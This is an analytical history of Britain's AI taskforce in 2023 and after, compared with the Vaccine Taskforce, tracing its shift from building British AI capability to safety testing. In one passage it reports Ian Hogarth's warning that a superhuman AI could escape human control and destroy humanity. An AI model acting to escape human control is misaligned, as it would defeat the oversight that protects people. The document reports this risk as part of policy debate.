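The Vaccine Taskforce gave up some openness to move quickly. The National Audit Office found that it did not use a common scoring system to assess vaccines, which made it harder to compare how it had chosen each one. Officials replied that ministers were deciding as information arrived and could not have compared different types of vaccine directly. The auditors also agreed not to publish the prices of individual contracts, because the business department said publishing them would damage ongoing negotiations. Four of the first five contracts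 set no limit on what taxpayers might have to pay for successful claims that a vaccine had caused harm.

Bringing in people from the industry also created conflicts of interest. By December 2020, 38 members of the Vaccine Taskforce had registered at least one. The department said it already had checks and circulated the register weekly, and ministers, not the outside experts, made the final decisions. The AI taskforce faced the same problem, and Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

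Public Health England, which had long experience of vaccination programmes, complained that the senior boards did not always include people who knew how to deliver vaccines. NHS England said the Vaccine Taskforce had consulted it regularly, but neither body had regular senior representation until September 2020. An AI taskforce that hoped to run pilots in hospitals and schools could easily have repeated this mistake.

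The most important objection for AI is that the Vaccine Taskforce's approach might not work outside an emergency. ConservativeHome described sceptics' view that a government can concentrate on one aim in "wartime" but has many in peacetime, and that good leadership is hard to reproduce. Health officials also told the National Audit Office that the emergency arrangements might not suit efficient long-term work.

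Bingham argued that her methods would work in ordinary times if government changed its culture and recruited more scientists. But she also described how quickly the old habits returned. In September 2021 the government cancelled its order with Valneva, a French company that was building a vaccine plant in Scotland at Britain's request, and accused the company of breaching the contract. If the Vaccine Taskforce's approach could not survive in vaccines once the worst of the emergency had passed, it would be hard to transfer to another field.

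### Hiring "at start-up speed"

The AI taskforce's clearest reported practical result was in hiring. In its first progress report, published in September 2023, Hogarth wrote that it was recruiting technical experts "at start-up speed". Computer Weekly reported that the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, which the taskforce described as a tenfold increase in 11 weeks. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

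A tenfold increase from almost nothing can still leave a small team, and total years of experience show little about what people can do together. Hogarth reported a total of 150 years in *Second progress report*, by which time the research team had tripled in capacity. Headcount is easier to interpret. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers nearly eight months after his appointment and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The Vaccine Taskforce had brought in 80 outsiders in about the same time, but they did many kinds of work and included consultants on short placements.

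Recruitment was still hard, despite the taskforce's speed. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report*, Hogarth called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government "the hardest challenge we have faced", because their pay elsewhere had soared and the leading AI organisations offered prestige and a chance to learn. The Vaccine Taskforce could ask people to help end a pandemic for a few months, whereas the AI taskforce was offering work with no obvious end date and competing for recruits with the companies whose models it wanted to study.

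In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government used the same model. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a new AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, and Ilott became its head. Coleman and Lawrence welcomed it but urged ministers to give it a single mission, a ring-fenced budget and powers over other departments.

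## Was the taskforce meant to build AI or to make it safe?

In March 2023 ministers wanted the taskforce to strengthen British capability in foundation models, but by June they wanted it to concentrate on safety research. They didn't formally drop the first aim until November, though the taskforce did little to pursue it, and later governments gave the work to other bodies.

### Three statements of purpose

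The March Refresh described the taskforce in terms of sovereign capability, advice to ministers and benefit to the economy. In April the government added safety, mainly to encourage people to use the technology, and Donelan called it "the greatest capability we can develop". Safety here meant reliability, such as a hospital being able to depend on a product it had bought.

When the UK government named Hogarth as chair on 18 June, it put safety research first, calling it "a key focus" for the months before the global summit on AI safety that Britain was to host that autumn. The taskforce would also inform work on "international guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. Hogarth said Sunak wanted to "supercharge the field of AI safety", which Hogarth thought had too little money and too few people.

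The government still expected the taskforce to help build British capability in foundation models, and Chloe Smith, the technology secretary while Donelan was on maternity leave, wanted British firms to have AI tools they could trust. But the June release omitted the word "sovereign" and any mention of public service procurement or the pilots DSIT had promised eight weeks earlier.

### From Hogarth's essay to the Downing Street meeting

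In mid-April, before DSIT announced the £100 million, Hogarth had published a Financial Times essay, which Longreads summarised in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He warned that a superhuman AI could escape human control and make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He urged companies to collaborate instead of racing, to accept some government oversight and to spend more on alignment, research into making AI systems act as people intend.

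He was not hostile to the technology. He invested in AI start-ups and had been an early backer of the American company Anthropic, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the end of the *FT* essay he wrote about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015 while her family hoped for a new treatment. He said he understood why people wanted to believe in what AI might do.

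Ministers therefore knew Hogarth's views when they chose him as chair. They may have picked him because they had already decided to put safety first, rather than because the essay changed their minds.

On 24 May, Sunak and Smith met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), described the purpose as joint action on safe and responsible AI. Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), a Reuters report, listed the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats" (threats to humanity's survival). They also discussed voluntary measures the companies were considering.

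In June, ministers announced that the companies had promised early access to their models. This gave the taskforce useful work it could afford.

### The June Blair-Hague report

Blair and Hague published their second report, *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*, on 13 June, five days before ministers named Hogarth. They supported the taskforce but wanted it to have more money and freedom. They wrote that its £100 million was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget, and that it needed protection from Treasury business cases, which require people to predict what research will discover.

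They thought the taskforce should first look for problems worth solving, while remaining free to invest. It would then take its chosen areas to the Prime Minister and adopt a firmer mission, more like that of the Vaccine Taskforce. They gave it two objectives: to help create "safe, democratic AI" and to get the technology used for the public good.

Blair and Hague's most ambitious proposal was a separate national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel. Its scientists would test the most capable models, work out how to control them and look for other kinds of AI that are easier to understand. They would stay close to the cutting edge but would not advance it without improvements in safety. Blair and Hague hoped Sentinel would eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator.

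In February, the two men had wanted a public laboratory so that the state would own some of the technology. In June, they wanted one mainly to examine what companies had built. So opinion was shifting outside the government as well as inside it, including among people who had called for sovereign AI.

To make room for Sentinel, Blair and Hague proposed winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, which they said had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. In Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, Sir Adrian Smith, who led the institute, defended it as "uniquely placed" to give the government technical advice. Ministers did not adopt Sentinel under that name, but the AI Safety Institute they created in November had a similar job, testing advanced models.

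Blair and Hague also recommended that the head of the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister. This recommendation changed very little, because the Refresh had already said that the taskforce would report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and DSIT had added the word "directly" in April. The June announcement applied the same arrangement to Hogarth personally. If Blair and Hague wanted to remove the technology secretary from the reporting line, ministers did not take their advice.

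DSIT also kept administrative control of the taskforce. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said in a September statement (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023) that a senior DSIT official oversaw the taskforce's civil servants. The department's top civil servant remained the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

### The end of the AI Council

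Blair and Hague also recommended dissolving the AI Council. It met for the last time on 21 June, eight days after their report and three days after Hogarth's appointment. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2023), a DSIT director told members that the department would replace the council with a looser group of advisers, whom officials could consult as needed, and would invite current members to join. Members also discussed where Britain should focus its AI safety research.

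Blair and Hague had complained that the government's advisers missed large language models until ChatGPT made headlines. Wendy Hall rejected this in October, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said the Council had written to the minister responsible, who she thought was George Freeman, and had been planning for sovereign capability before ChatGPT appeared. The surviving memo dates from the month after ChatGPT's release, so it supports her only in part. She also said she had heard nothing about the new group of advisers since the summer.

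In November, Camrose gave the Communications and Digital Committee a more mundane explanation for the Council's closure. He said that members had reached the end of their terms, and that quarterly meetings kept officials busy preparing for the next one or following up on the last. He denied that the Council had failed to keep the government informed. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a DSIT official who appeared with him, went further and said that insights from "the AI Council and others" had driven the creation of the taskforce. She didn't mention the December memo, but this is the clearest official acknowledgement of the Council's influence.

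Despite the timing, Blair and Hague probably did not cause the Council's closure. Eight days is very little time to close a committee and plan its replacement, and Camrose's explanation is enough to account for the closure.

### Why safety might have come first anyway

Ministers had never decided to build a British model, so they did not cancel one. In March they asked the taskforce to propose its own mission, and in April Sunak told Tech Monitor that building models was only one of the possibilities. They had also raised safety before the Downing Street meeting, in the April release and when the head of GCHQ briefed the Cabinet.

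Hogarth gave the best defence of the new priorities to the Communications and Digital Committee in September. He said that when he arrived, DSIT had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise the technology secretary. Private companies were building the most advanced models and judging whether they were safe. He thought OpenAI had made an earnest effort to test GPT-4 before releasing it, but he didn't want governments to rely on companies "marking their own homework".

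The most urgent concern was that AI might make cyberattacks or biological attacks easier. Hogarth wanted to bring together people at AI companies, who knew the models, and people in the security services, who knew the threats. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the new head of GCHQ.

Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than create opportunities. "No, not at all," Hogarth replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said he would deal with the national security risks first and build up other work alongside. He thought, from his experience with start-ups, people who tried to do everything at once usually achieved nothing.

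This was a reasonable way to run a small team, and it was closer to the original lobbying than it looked. In April the AI Council had itself put rigorous testing first among the functions of a national capability. Knowing how to test models also helps officials when they buy them.

### What the critics thought had gone wrong

Hall had supported the taskforce because she expected it to consider whether Britain should develop its own large language models. By October she thought it had "very much gone off on safety" and risks to national security. She considered that work worthwhile but "very narrow", and worried that the government was neglecting skills, adoption and more immediate dangers such as facial recognition. She wanted the taskforce to return to the question of a British model, and a new council to watch over the rest.

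Neil Lawrence had anticipated the change. On 6 June, before Hogarth's appointment, he wrote to Smith in his role as interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government advisory body, and warned her against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). He preferred practical measures already under way, including the Online Safety Bill and a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, and he supported the white paper's plan to rely on existing regulators.

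His letter was about the public debate and did not mention the taskforce. When he gave evidence alongside Hogarth in September, he said he was "very supportive" of backing a project like this from the top of government. But he asked why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since the Pentagon ran the equivalent American taskforce. He also warned that a central group of specialists may learn quickly but struggle to spread what it knows through the rest of an organisation.

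The critics' best evidence is Hogarth's own account, in which Sunak told him to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out the right guardrails for AI. Hogarth did not mention public services or British industry when he described that instruction. The seven people on his first advisory board were AI researchers, security officials, a doctor and Matt Clifford, and none was there to represent British companies.

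Other work suffered too, according to Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, a publicly funded body that helps companies adopt new technology. He told the Lords that officials he worked with had left their usual jobs to prepare for the summit.

In November the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Camrose to admit that the government had shifted its emphasis to safety after publishing the white paper. "I do acknowledge that," he said. He attributed the shift to the amount of work that had gone into the summit and the new institute, and maintained that the government didn't really have to choose between safety and innovation because nobody would adopt AI they couldn't trust. The committee was not persuaded, and concluded in its February 2024 report that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to opportunities and nearer risks.

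Camrose's argument was the one Donelan had made in April, but the taskforce's work no longer matched it. Research into whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is valuable, but it does little to help a head teacher decide whether to buy a marking assistant. Ministers used the word "safety" throughout, but what they mainly meant by it changed from reliable products to protection against national security threats. The critics were therefore right that the purpose had changed. Their case was weaker if they thought the change had deprived Britain of its own model, because the taskforce never had the money to build a leading one, though it could have afforded some pilots.

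### The missing pilots

DSIT had expected the first pilots in public services by late October 2023. Lawrence told the Lords that he had chaired a group for DSIT that suggested projects for the taskforce, some of which involved working closely with government call centres.

On 12 September, six weeks before the deadline, Hogarth said he had so far spent the money mainly on recruiting researchers. He had ten with expertise in the most advanced AI, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in the private sector. A week later, Camrose still listed public sector uses among the taskforce's jobs.

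By 28 November the deadline had passed. When Stowell asked where the government was discussing the use of large language models in public services, Camrose suggested the models might reduce teachers' paperwork or make use of health data. He said departments were working out their own approaches, and he didn't expect models that served several departments until the following year. He did not mention a taskforce pilot, and there is no sign that the taskforce ran one.

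When ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, they gave it the taskforce's safety research and testing, and left public sector uses and wider British capability with DSIT. They had already renamed the taskforce the "Frontier AI Taskforce" in September to acknowledge its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI".

### How the sovereign aim came back

Camrose told the Lords that the government saw advantages "in principle" in a sovereign large language model but was waiting for evidence. Sunak had said in April that he would wait for the taskforce's advice on the same question, so ministers were no closer to an answer seven months later. They had, however, found long-term money for safety, and Camrose said the institute would receive about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total.

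Clifford, who had helped to set up the taskforce, revived the sovereign aim under the next government. In the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, he recommended a new unit to give Britain a larger stake in the most advanced AI. Ministers agreed, and that June they promised the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, five times the taskforce's initial funding. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched it as Sovereign AI in April 2026. In her speech that month, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, she described it as combining the speed of venture capital with the weight of a nation. It offered to invest in British companies, which is closer to what Blair and Hague had wanted from procurement in February 2023 than to a single model built by the state.

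The idea gained more force in June 2026, when the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models and British users lost access for three weeks. Britain had become very good at examining other countries' AI, but it still needed their permission to do so. Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence noted that the controls also cut off the AI Security Institute, even though it had been one of the few organisations to test an earlier Anthropic model before release.

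The following month the Cabinet Office gave most of the original remit to Lord Vallance's new AI taskforce, which was to "transform public services and unlock growth", much as DSIT had hoped in April 2023. The AI Security Institute remained separate. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published the same week, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

### Did it begin at Downing Street?

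The New York Times article that The Star carried in 2026 traces the AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. The article does not give a month, but the names match those at the 24 May meeting.

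Ministers had announced the taskforce ten weeks before that meeting and funded it a month before, and a civil servant was already running it by 26 April. The taskforce therefore cannot have originated at the meeting. It then became the institute, with the same chair.

The meeting better explains what the taskforce became. Ministers had been promising pilots in public services, but less than four weeks after the meeting they had a programme of safety research and a chair who wanted to slow the race to superhuman AI. Sunak described the meeting three years later, when the institute was the part of his AI policy that other governments were copying, and he may have given the meeting more weight than it had at the time.
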